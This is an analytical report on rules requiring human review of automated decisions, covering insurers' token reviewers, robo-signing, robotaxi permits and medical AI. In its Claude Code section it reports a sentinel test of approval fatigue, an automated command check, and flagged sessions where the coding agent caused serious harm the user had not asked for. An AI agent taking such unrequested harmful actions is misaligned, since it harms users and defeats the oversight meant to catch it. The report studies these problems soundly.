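*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws, and found two flaws. First, according to most of the research, people cannot reliably perform the tasks the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms. They give the public a "false sense of security" and let agencies and software vendors shift the blame for harm to the employee who was supposed to prevent it.

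The experiments are fairly good evidence of the first flaw, though the knee scans show that it is not universal. The second is harder to prove because it assumes that some governments would have rejected or fixed an algorithm if they could not have promised human oversight. If they would have used it anyway, the policy did not legitimise it in any way that mattered, although it may still have shifted the blame.

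Green rejects leaving decisions to algorithms without human oversight, and would have agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. Other writers are more willing to remove people from decisions. The legal scholar Orly Lobel argues that the law should recognise a right to automated decision-making alongside the right to a human decision. Collins would remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like the one in Dell'Acqua's experiment. On this view, a rule that requires a human decision-maker can harm the people it is meant to protect, as when an officer wrongly turns down an applicant whom an accurate system would have approved.

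*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* gives an economic reason to remove humans from some tasks but not others. Human discretion is valuable because circumstances change in ways that nobody can fully anticipate. It loses much of its value where a machine can compute everything relevant to a decision, as it might when compiling and sending a simple newsletter. The article notes, however, that no corporation has yet eliminated managers' discretion.

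### When removing the reviewer reduces errors

Frequent failures by reviewers are not reason enough for firms to remove them. A reviewer who misses 80 per cent of the AI's errors still improves its decisions if she leaves the correct ones alone. Whether removing her reduces errors depends on how often the AI errs without her and how often she makes a correct output wrong.

As before, let *p* be the AI's error rate and *d* the share of errors the reviewer catches, and let *s* be the share of correct outputs she wrongly changes. The share of wrong decisions is *p* without her and (1 − *d*)*p* + *s*(1 − *p*) with her. Removing her therefore reduces errors only if *p* is below *s*/(*d* + *s*). The table applies this to the two medical experiments.

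| Reviewers | Errors caught (*d*) | Correct outputs spoiled (*s*) | Removal reduces errors if the AI's error rate is below | AI's error rate in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians reading knee scans | 67% | 0.7% | 1% | 9% |
| Very experienced radiologists reading mammograms | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% | 30% |
| Inexperienced radiologists reading mammograms | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% | 30% |

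The clinicians prevented about ten times as many errors as they introduced, so removing them would have made the results worse. Removing the inexperienced radiologists would have improved the results, while the very experienced ones made little difference. The thresholds are rough, since people would probably treat a more reliable AI differently. Still, a rule requiring a human to approve each decision can help or harm, depending on who reviews.

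The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose the lender's AI errs in 1 per cent of 100,000 small-loan applications a year, and each error costs EUR 200. An officer who catches 60 per cent of the errors saves EUR 120,000, but her review costs EUR 300,000. Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 errors allow organised fraud costing EUR 50,000 each. If she catches six of those ten and 60 per cent of the rest, she saves about EUR 419,000, more than her review costs. If she catches only one of the ten and still 60 per cent of the rest, the saving falls to about EUR 169,000, and the lender loses money by employing her.

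The decision can therefore depend on a handful of cases, and the experiments provide little evidence about such cases. They mostly measure average accuracy in samples of a few dozen or a few hundred cases, where errors are frequent enough to count. An officer who meets one serious fraud in 10,000 files is in a different position from a radiologist who sees 12 wrong suggestions in 40. The officer may have stopped paying attention by the time the fraud appears, or it may be so unusual that she notices it at once.

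Some failures also affect many cases at once. A software update that makes the AI misread payslips may cause thousands of wrong refusals in one afternoon. A human monitor can notice the jump in refusals and stop the system, even if she would judge individual files poorly. Evidence that people review single cases badly is therefore a reason to stop having them review each case, but a much weaker reason to remove human monitoring altogether.

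Lenders have a strong case for removing the human reviewer from ordinary small loans, where the AI is accurate and mistakes cost little. The case is equally strong where no oversight rule exists, so a lender that removes the reviewer for this reason is not responding to the rule.

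## Do firms meet the requirement with reviewers who do not review?

Some firms use reviewers who do not review, and the best-documented cases arise under reserved-decision rules, which require a human to make a particular decision. A lender under such a rule cannot lawfully drop the officer who reviews small loans, even if she makes the results worse, but it can keep her as a token reviewer. In the break-even model, at an error rate of 2 per cent, this costs only EUR 0.10 more per application than having no human.

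### Robo-signing before AI

Token sign-off also happens without AI. In many US states, a mortgage company has to go to court to take a borrower's home. It usually proves the debt with an affidavit, in which an employee swears from personal knowledge that the borrower has defaulted and owes a certain sum. After the housing crash of 2008, mortgage companies had far more affidavits to file, and some had employees sign them in bulk without checking the records, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

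A team leader at GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or about one per minute of his working time. The affidavits looked in order. Lawyers for homeowners exposed the practice by questioning him under oath, including in a Maine case in June 2010. That autumn GMAC halted evictions in 23 states, and other large lenders also paused foreclosures.

In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers reached a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other misconduct. They had to make sure signers had reviewed the records, stop paying staff in ways that rewarded haste, and accept an independent monitor. The founder of DocX, a firm whose staff had forged signatures on mortgage documents, went to prison.

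The companies could not respond by removing the signer, because software cannot swear an oath. They had to slow down or employ more people.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many US states require an insurer's own doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, did many of these reviews in bulk. Its PXDX system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checks whether Cigna covers a test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. If not, the claim goes to a company doctor for rejection. Former employees said that the doctors signed these rejections in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that it took only 10 seconds to sign 50.

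According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims. At three minutes per claim, the denials would have taken 15,000 hours, or nearly 50 doctors working full-time for the two months.

Cigna saved money by making claims cheaper to reject. Former executives told ProPublica that processing an ordinary denial, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so insurers often found it cheaper to pay small bills. Until 2014, Cigna paid every claim for a certain nerve test without review. A company presentation estimated that adding the test to the PXDX list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, so a review costing more than that would have cancelled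 the saving.

The duty to have a doctor review denials had protected patients in a way that legislators may not have planned. Real review was expensive, so insurers approved small claims automatically. Patients lost that protection when review became a formality.

This case shows little sign of a push towards full automation. Without the duty, Cigna could have let the software reject claims with no signature. If regulators had strictly enforced the duty, Cigna would probably have gone back to paying many of these claims without anyone looking at them, which is also full automation, but in the patient's favour. The duty most likely explains the doctors' clicks. The clicks cost Cigna almost nothing, so the main harm was false reassurance. Patients received a letter signed by a doctor and could assume that the doctor had considered their case. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of them to appeal.

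Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews do not deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that the system is an "algorithm".

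Cigna is right that some claims need little review. If a policy plainly excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, comparing two codes may be enough. But in other cases the codes may not show whether a test was justified. Cigna refused to pay $350 for one patient's vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been justified.

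No court has yet decided whether the doctors' review was adequate. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a proposed class action proceed because Cigna itself requires a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed the plaintiffs' main claim, for unpaid benefits, but allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. Two of the six original plaintiffs remain. In their proposed *Joint Stipulation and Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties report that Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They asked for a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' brief on whether the case can proceed as a class action. Trial was then set for 30 November 2027.

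### UnitedHealth's one per cent target

The dispute at UnitedHealth, another large insurer, is more about whether reviewers were free to disagree with the software than about how much time they had. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million others. The plaintiffs are people who were insured through Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of US public insurance for older people, or their heirs. They allege that UnitedHealth used the software in place of doctors to cut off care. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and describes it as "a guide".

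The news site STAT reported that managers told clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the projected days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the target applied to a coordinator's average, she could give one patient an extra week only by shortening other patients' stays. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If so, their position was much like that of the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged overrides.

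The lawsuit is better known for a claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". Potter, a critic of the industry, explains that this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate is probably well below 90 per cent, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong.

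UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to a 2024 Senate investigation cited in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). Staff who simply followed the software could have produced this increase, but so could careful doctors applying a stricter company policy.

UnitedHealth appears to have kept people in the process. It told the court that thousands of current and former employees had been involved in decisions to issue notices ending coverage. The plaintiffs' contract claims survived because the company had promised in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' judgement, how it evaluated and paid the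 coordinators, and what its internal AI review board did. The court-ordered documents could show whether staff were free to disagree with nH Predict. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification, and the case should be ready for trial about a year later, according to the US District Court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

An insurer could weaken a contract claim by deleting such promises from its documents without changing its practice, but it would still have any duty set by legislation.

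### Laws that reserve denials for clinicians

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, is the best-known recent law of this kind. It allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Insurers may use software in the process, but it must consider the patient's own history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer gains little by arguing that its system is only a list of codes, but a simple enough list would fall outside the EU's AI Act.

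Other states have different rules. Texas bars automated systems from making a denial, even in part. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement, which seems intended to prevent directors from signing denials in batches.

Even before SB 1120, California allowed only clinicians to make these denials. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case say the company broke this older rule by letting an algorithm decide. If they are right, an insurer ignored the rule for years, and repeating it in a law that mentions AI will not achieve much unless someone checks the reviews.

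There is little evidence of the new laws' effect. SB 1120 lets the state inspect insurers' tools but does not make insurers publish how many doctors review denials, how long they take or how often they disagree with the software. A good study would compare these figures before and after the law, and against figures from states without one, but no such study seems to exist yet. Denial rates alone would be hard to interpret, since an insurer might deny fewer claims because its doctors had become more careful or because it had stopped reviewing cheap claims.

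The laws leave insurers free to automate approvals. An insurer that has to pay for real review of every denial has a reason to approve more claims automatically, as Cigna did with the nerve test. The rule could then raise the share of fully automated decisions, which would be a push toward full automation in the strict sense. Few patients would complain, although everyone who pays premiums would share the cost of unnecessary treatment.

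### Closing a worker's account

The EU's Platform Work Directive applies a reserved-decision rule to companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which assign work through apps. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or make any other decision that harms the worker as much. Without that last provision, a platform could leave a driver's account open but stop offering rides. Platforms may still assign ordinary jobs automatically, but they must have enough competent people to oversee the systems. These people must have the authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. A target like the one STAT described at UnitedHealth would be hard to reconcile with these protections.

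Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia were the only member states to put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of it, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the day before the deadline. Unions fear that some of the late countries will use implementation to weaken existing labour law, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026).

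A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so in most of the EU a platform that closes accounts automatically does not yet breach this rule. It may still breach Article 22 of the GDPR, as the Dutch authority found in Uber's case.

Because of the delay, researchers could compare Italy and Germany on how many people review account closures and how many closures those reviewers reject. The comparison will work only if platforms treat the two countries differently. A company that runs one system for all of Europe may add reviewers everywhere at once, and the rule would then seem to have had no effect.

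### What review times and override rates can show

Most evidence about token review consists of review times and override rates, because firms record both automatically. Neither is enough to identify a token reviewer.

A very short review time can rule out careful reading, since nobody reads a medical file in 1.2 seconds. But an average can hide differences between cases. Suppose a doctor signs 990 denials at 0.2 seconds each and spends 100 seconds on each of ten others. Her average is also 1.2 seconds. If the software had correctly marked those ten as doubtful, she might be using her time well, much as under the best policy in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. If she chose them at random, 99 per cent of the patients got no review and the others got one only by chance. A long review time proves even less, since a file can be open without being read.

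Override rates can be just as misleading. Suppose two insurers each use software that proposes 10,000 denials a year, and the doctors who review them overturn only the denials that are wrong.

| | Careful doctor, accurate software | Token reviewer, poor software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials proposed | 125 | 1,000 |
| Denials overturned | 100 | 100 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 10% |
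| Wrong denials that take effect | 25 | 900 |

The override rates are identical, yet patients of the second insurer suffer 36 times as many wrong denials.

Sentinel cases, which contain a known error, can be used to distinguish the careful doctor from the token reviewer. Each insurer asks a panel of specialists to prepare 100 denials that are certainly wrong, mixes them into its doctor's ordinary files, and makes sure that none reaches a patient. The careful doctor should overturn about 80 of them and the token reviewer about 10.

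The same test can be used to estimate the software's error rate. If a reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors and overturns a share *o* of the ordinary denials, the error rate is roughly *o*/*d*. For the careful doctor, this is 1 per cent divided by 0.8, or 1.25 per cent. For the token reviewer, it is 1 per cent divided by 0.1, or 10 per cent. The second estimate is rough, because a reviewer who catches 10 of 100 sentinel cases might have a true catch rate between about 5 and 17 per cent. That puts the software's error rate between about 6 and 20 per cent, still far higher than the first insurer's.

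Testing reviewers with planted errors has weaknesses. A reviewer who overturned every denial would catch all the planted errors, so the insurer also has to check how many correct denials she overturns. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or she will learn to spot them. The test also does not show why she let an error through. A coordinator with a 1 per cent target may see that a patient needs another week and still sign the denial to meet it, and testing her more often will not change that.

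A good result can also become outdated. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own research that people come to rely more on systems that give them direct answers, and then miss even obvious errors. An insurer would therefore need to test its reviewers with planted errors throughout the year.

Outside evidence can sometimes make a low override rate suspicious without such a test. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. If a platform's automatic deactivations were wrong that often, a reviewer who rejected only 1 per cent of them would miss almost all the errors. But the survey relies on workers' own accounts, and some of them may have been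 cleared because of information a first reviewer would not have had.

### Who takes the blame

A token reviewer's name is on any wrong decision she approves, even though someone else chose the software, the workload and the targets. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's 2019 account, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

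One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, who had acted on misleading information. An insurance doctor who sees two codes and no medical file has a similar problem, but her employer could easily have shown her the file.

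The legal record here only partly fits Elish's argument about where blame tends to fall. The mortgage servicers paid for the settlement, not the employees who had signed the affidavits, and the patients are suing Cigna and UnitedHealth, not the doctors. Individuals have mostly suffered damage to their reputations. ProPublica named three Cigna doctors and published the number of claims each had denied. A doctor who gets less public attention could still face a complaint to her licensing board, and an ordinary employee could lose her job over an error she had no time to find.

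A firm may value a token reviewer because she can take the blame. If her signature reduces the lender's expected liability by more than the extra EUR 0.10 per application, the lender will employ her even where no law requires it. The presence of a token reviewer therefore does not prove that an oversight rule has backfired.

Blaming a reviewer makes sense only if she could have done otherwise. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on AI in public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) say reviewers need training and enough time, as well as the authority and information that the EDPS lists. They also observe that agencies often adopt AI to process large numbers of cases efficiently, which tempts them to cut reviewers' time and training. An employer that has made those cuts is mainly at fault for the inadequate review.

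Token reviewers also create a risk for the firm, because they can testify about how little they did. GMAC's affidavits were accepted until a lawyer questioned the man who had signed them. A firm that automates fully has no such witness, though it still has records of what its software decided.

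## Have oversight rules led firms to design the human out?

No oversight rule clearly caused a firm to design the human out in any of the best-documented cases. Companies that removed people mostly did so for other reasons, such as because test drivers stopped watching the road or patients had no specialist nearby. A rule can be the cause only if the firm knew of it or expected it when deciding to remove people, and similar firms without the rule should have been slower to do so.

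### Google's test drivers stop watching the road

Google started work on self-driving cars in 2009. Its early design drove itself on motorways but relied on a person to take over in dangerous situations. The company saw this as a quick way to bring a product to market, according to AM-online's *Google admits drivers fell asleep in tests of self-driving cars* (2017).

In autumn 2012 Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, lent employees cars with this system for their commute. The employees promised in writing to pay attention all the time and knew they would be filmed. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes one who turned round at 65 miles an hour to look for a laptop on the back seat. Test users also napped and put on make-up, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017).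 Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, later told reporters that Google dropped the handover design a couple of days after the napping incident, according to CleanTechnica's *Google/Waymo Stopped Testing Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2017).

Google had considered ways to keep drivers attentive, but in a US government study some drivers took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control. A car at 65 miles an hour travels almost 500 metres in that time. Even a driver who reacted quickly might not understand the traffic around her well enough to make the right decision. Google also wanted to serve people who cannot drive, and they could not travel alone in a car that needs a licensed driver.

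No oversight rule appears among these reasons. Chris Urmson, who led the technical work, told a US Senate committee that Google made the decision in 2013 (*Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson*, 2016). By then, a California law allowed autonomous vehicles to be tested only with a driver ready to take over. But the law also required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules for vehicles with and without a driver inside, so it gave Google no obvious reason to prefer a driverless design.

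Both accounts come from Google, which wanted permission to run driverless cars and had an interest in presenting human drivers as the danger. But Google gave up what it considered a quick route to market, which makes its explanation more believable.

Other carmakers kept the handover from car to driver. Their cars are Level 3, which means they drive themselves under certain conditions but the driver must take over when asked. A Level 4 car needs no driver within the area and conditions it was designed for. China conditionally approved two Level 3 models in 2025 (Zhang, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The country's new safety standard, which applies from July 2027 (CNA, *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, 2026), requires Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over.

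Here a rule burdens designs that keep a human more than designs that don't, as the backfire argument assumes. But the burden is probably too small to push firms toward full autonomy, because a camera that watches the driver costs far less than developing a car that never needs one.

### California's draft rule

In December 2015 California proposed rules for selling or leasing self-driving cars to the public. The California DMV's *Summary of Draft Autonomous Vehicles Deployment Regulations* (2015) required a licensed driver with a special certificate in every car. The driver would have to monitor the car at all times, be able to take over immediately, and take responsibility for any traffic violations. The draft excluded driverless cars until manufacturers had more experience testing them.

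California's draft rules for driverless cars effectively forbade Google's plan, as Robohub's *California's new DMV regulations may kill the state's robocar lead* (2015) observed. Google said it was "gravely disappointed", according to The Drive's *Why Is Google 'Gravely Disappointed' by California's Driverless Car Proposals?*.

But Google had chosen its design more than two years earlier. In May 2015, Urmson had announced in *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes* (2015) that prototypes built to do all the driving would go onto public roads that summer. The draft gave Google a reason to return to the handover design, the only kind of car it could have sold in California, but Google instead asked Congress for a federal route to approval.

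The draft also had little immediate effect on the use of test drivers. In March 2016 all 56 of Google's vehicles still had them, and the prototypes had removable steering wheels and pedals for them to use. California began allowing driverless testing in 2018 and gave Waymo the first permit that October. If anything, the state's caution kept drivers in cars longer.

Driverless cars also appeared where no such rule applied. Waymo was testing cars in Arizona with nobody at the wheel in 2017, a year before it received its California permit. In Texas, driverless fleets were on the road before the state required a licence. The state tightened its rules after robotaxis blocked emergency crews, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). If California's driver requirement had caused companies to build driverless cars, they probably would not have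 removed the driver in other states first.

### Staged permits and remote supervisors

California now sets out the stages in more detail. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for commercial deployment, under rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. Robotaxi companies must also satisfy the state's utilities commission, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

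China's rules for taxis are stricter about how many human supervisors must remain. The Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allow remote supervision of fully autonomous taxis but set a minimum ratio of supervisors to vehicles. According to IoT World Today's *China Reveals Self-Driving Vehicles Safety Guidelines*, this means one person can supervise at most three taxis at a time.

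| Regime | When the person on board may leave | Who must remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| California, cars | After 50,000 test miles with a safety driver; commercial service needs another 50,000 without one | Trained remote staff, and a link that answers emergency crews within 30 seconds |
| California, heavy vehicles | After 500,000 test miles with a safety driver; commercial service needs another 500,000 without one | The same |
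| China, taxis | When the vehicle is fully autonomous and the city government approves | At least one remote safety officer for every three taxis |
| China, buses | Never | A driver or safety officer on board |

California's mileage requirement is too cheap to push firms towards autonomy. At an average of 20 miles an hour, the required 50,000 miles take 2,500 hours. If a safety driver costs $40 an hour, that comes to $100,000, and a careful company would probably have tested with a driver for that long anyway.

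Safety drivers become expensive when the company runs a large service. At the same wage, they would cost about $47 million a year for a fleet of 200 taxis operating 16 hours a day. This gives the company a strong reason to finish its safety case. But it would save the same wages by removing the drivers even if no permit were required, so the permit only determines when it can remove them.

The Chinese guidelines could push firms harder toward full autonomy. Suppose a company has 300 "highly" autonomous taxis on the road and thinks 100 people could safely supervise them from an office. The guidelines require an officer in each taxi, so it needs 300. If it improves its vehicles enough to count as "fully" autonomous, it can switch to 100 remote officers. Having to pay for more supervision than it would have chosen makes qualifying for the next stage more valuable to the company, as in the model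 of staged permits.

Once the company has qualified, the ratio has the opposite effect and gives it little reason to pay for improvements that only reduce the need for supervisors. If better technology allowed one person to supervise 20 taxis, the company would need only 15 people but would still have to employ 100.

The practical effect of these incentives is uncertain. The guidelines are a trial version, and local authorities may set stricter requirements. Robotaxi companies also save money by removing drivers even where no ratio applies, so driverless taxis in China are not evidence that the guidelines encouraged them.

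A fixed ratio does not guarantee good supervision either. China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months after about a hundred vehicles went out of control in Wuhan, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). With one supervisor for every three taxis, a ratio suited to faults that occur one at a time, about 34 people would have been responsible for those vehicles, and most would have had three emergencies at once.

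Other regulators are moving towards safety tests that do not depend on having a driver. In June 2026, the UN adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which require rigorous testing, audited safety management and continuous monitoring (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). US regulators are considering whether fully driverless vehicles still need steering wheels (Huang, *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard*, 2026). Dropping that requirement would let companies remove the controls as well as the driver, but this would result from loosening a rule that had kept equipment for humans in the car.

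Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, reports that work moves to other roles when the driver is removed, and that the world's commercial robotaxi fleet reached about 8,000 vehicles in 2025. A remote supervisor who can intervene is a human on the loop, so a driverless taxi may still fall short of full automation.

### Diagnosis without a specialist

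Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best if doctors find the damage early, but about half of Americans with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year, according to a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official quoted in CLP's *FDA Clears AI-Based Device to Detect Diabetes-Related Eye Problems*. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that examines photographs of the retina and decides whether the patient needs a specialist. No clinician has to interpret the images or the result, so staff with no background in eye care can use it, according to the University of Iowa Research Park (2018).

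The need for a specialist's reading did make an autonomous system worth building. If an eye doctor had to confirm each result, a family doctor's practice would have to send the images away and wait. IDx-DR needs no such confirmation, so the family doctor can discuss the result before the patient leaves.

But this need came mainly from a lack of access to specialists, and would have existed without any legal duty to consult one. A nurse legally free to interpret a retinal photograph still cannot do it well without training. The system's inventor, the ophthalmologist Michael Abramoff, says in Retinal Physician's *Conversations in Retina* that he wanted to find the disease in people who might otherwise go undiagnosed, including where no ophthalmologist is present. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Artificial Intelligence* traces his 22-year project to the number of patients who missed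 their yearly examinations.

Rules may still have contributed indirectly. Licensing laws limit who can practise as an eye doctor, which probably makes specialists scarcer and more expensive, and so makes autonomy more valuable. However, these laws long predate medical AI and apply to treatment as well as to reading images, so they don't really count as human oversight requirements.

The FDA's rules made autonomy harder to sell, because the company had to show that IDx-DR was safe without a clinician. The results of its trial in primary care appeared in August 2018, according to the University of Iowa's *FDA's first clearance of AI for autonomous detection of diabetic retinopathy* (2018). IDx-DR detected about 87 per cent of patients with more than mild diabetic retinopathy and correctly ruled it out in about 91 per cent of the others.

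How good these figures are depends on what would happen without the system. Suppose a practice has 500 patients with diabetes who never see an eye doctor, and 50 of them have the eye disease. If all 500 take the test, IDx-DR finds about 44 of the 50 and wrongly refers about 40 healthy patients. Without the test, the practice finds none. For patients who already see a good specialist every year, the six missed cases would be a much stronger argument against relying on the system alone.

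Chest X-rays are a different case, because a radiologist usually reads them already. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022. It issues a report by itself when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to radiologists. Its main appeal is saving radiologists time.

The saving may be modest. In 2023 Louis Plesner and colleagues tested the system on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It identified 99 per cent of the abnormal X-rays but cleared only 28 per cent of the normal ones. A hospital could therefore have automated about 8 per cent of all the reports.

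A law that required a radiologist to read every X-ray would not help Oxipit sell this feature, because hospitals could not lawfully use it to reduce the number of X-rays their radiologists read. Oxipit would have a reason to lobby for an exemption, but while the law lasted, hospitals would gain more from software that helps radiologists read faster. A strict duty to use a radiologist therefore mostly discourages autonomy, even though the high cost of a radiologist's time can encourage it.

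Oxipit's plan for introducing ChestLink resembles a staged permit. A hospital first runs the system on old X-rays, then uses it under radiologists' supervision, and only then lets it report alone. A cautious company can therefore keep people in the process at first even if no law requires it.

### Programmers who stop approving

No law generally requires programmers to approve each step a coding agent takes (a coding agent is an AI system that writes code and runs commands by itself). Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, still asked for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that these requests lead to approval fatigue. Users could switch the requests off, so their behaviour shows how much oversight people give up when they don't have to keep it.

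New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. After 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40 per cent, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*. Some of this growth may not come from greater trust. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of the Anthropic study behind these figures, notes that some users may be changing the default to suit their preferences. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it before their 750th session.

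Users who still receive permission requests approve 97 per cent of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but they reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. A plan describes a whole piece of work, so reading it can save the programmer a lot of trouble. A single command usually matters little, and the agent may ask about hundreds in a day.

The high approval rate could also mean that nearly all the commands are safe. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which served as a sentinel case. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

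An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had stopped. Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, which is very little added protection in return for interrupting a programmer all day.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose company depends on the code. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in letting its agent work longer without interruption. It found a similar pattern in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users chose the mode, and the ones who chose manual approval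 may have been doing riskier work.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The user still gets approval requests if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, but no person now reviews most commands individually.

The software company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted the check because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. Of these cases, this one comes closest to the backfire argument, since people who were asked to review too much stopped reviewing. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips the requests.

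However, the demand came from a product's default settings, and the engineers could legally avoid it. A legal duty to approve every command would remove that option, at least for firms that obeyed it. Many programmers would then probably keep clicking "approve" without reading. Mitchell and colleagues cite research finding that developers who use agents become "cognitively distant from the code they must review", which suggests that ordering them to pay more attention would achieve little by itself.

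### Trains and cockpits

US freight trains and passenger aircraft still carry crews. A permanent staffing rule should lower the return on investing in autonomy, as it did for the lender. If this effect is large, firms should invest less in autonomy where such a rule applies, and more once they expect the rule to end.

In April 2024 the US Federal Railroad Administration adopted a rule that requires at least two crew members on most trains. The rule has exceptions, and a railroad can apply to run some trains with one person if it shows that this is safe. The agency had withdrawn an earlier proposal in 2019, arguing that a rule on crew size would impede innovation and automation.

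Most large US railroads already ran freight trains with two-person crews before the 2024 rule, largely because of their agreements with unions. Such agreements may reduce the return on autonomy much as a law would, so comparing the years before and after 2024 would probably understate the effect of staffing requirements in general.

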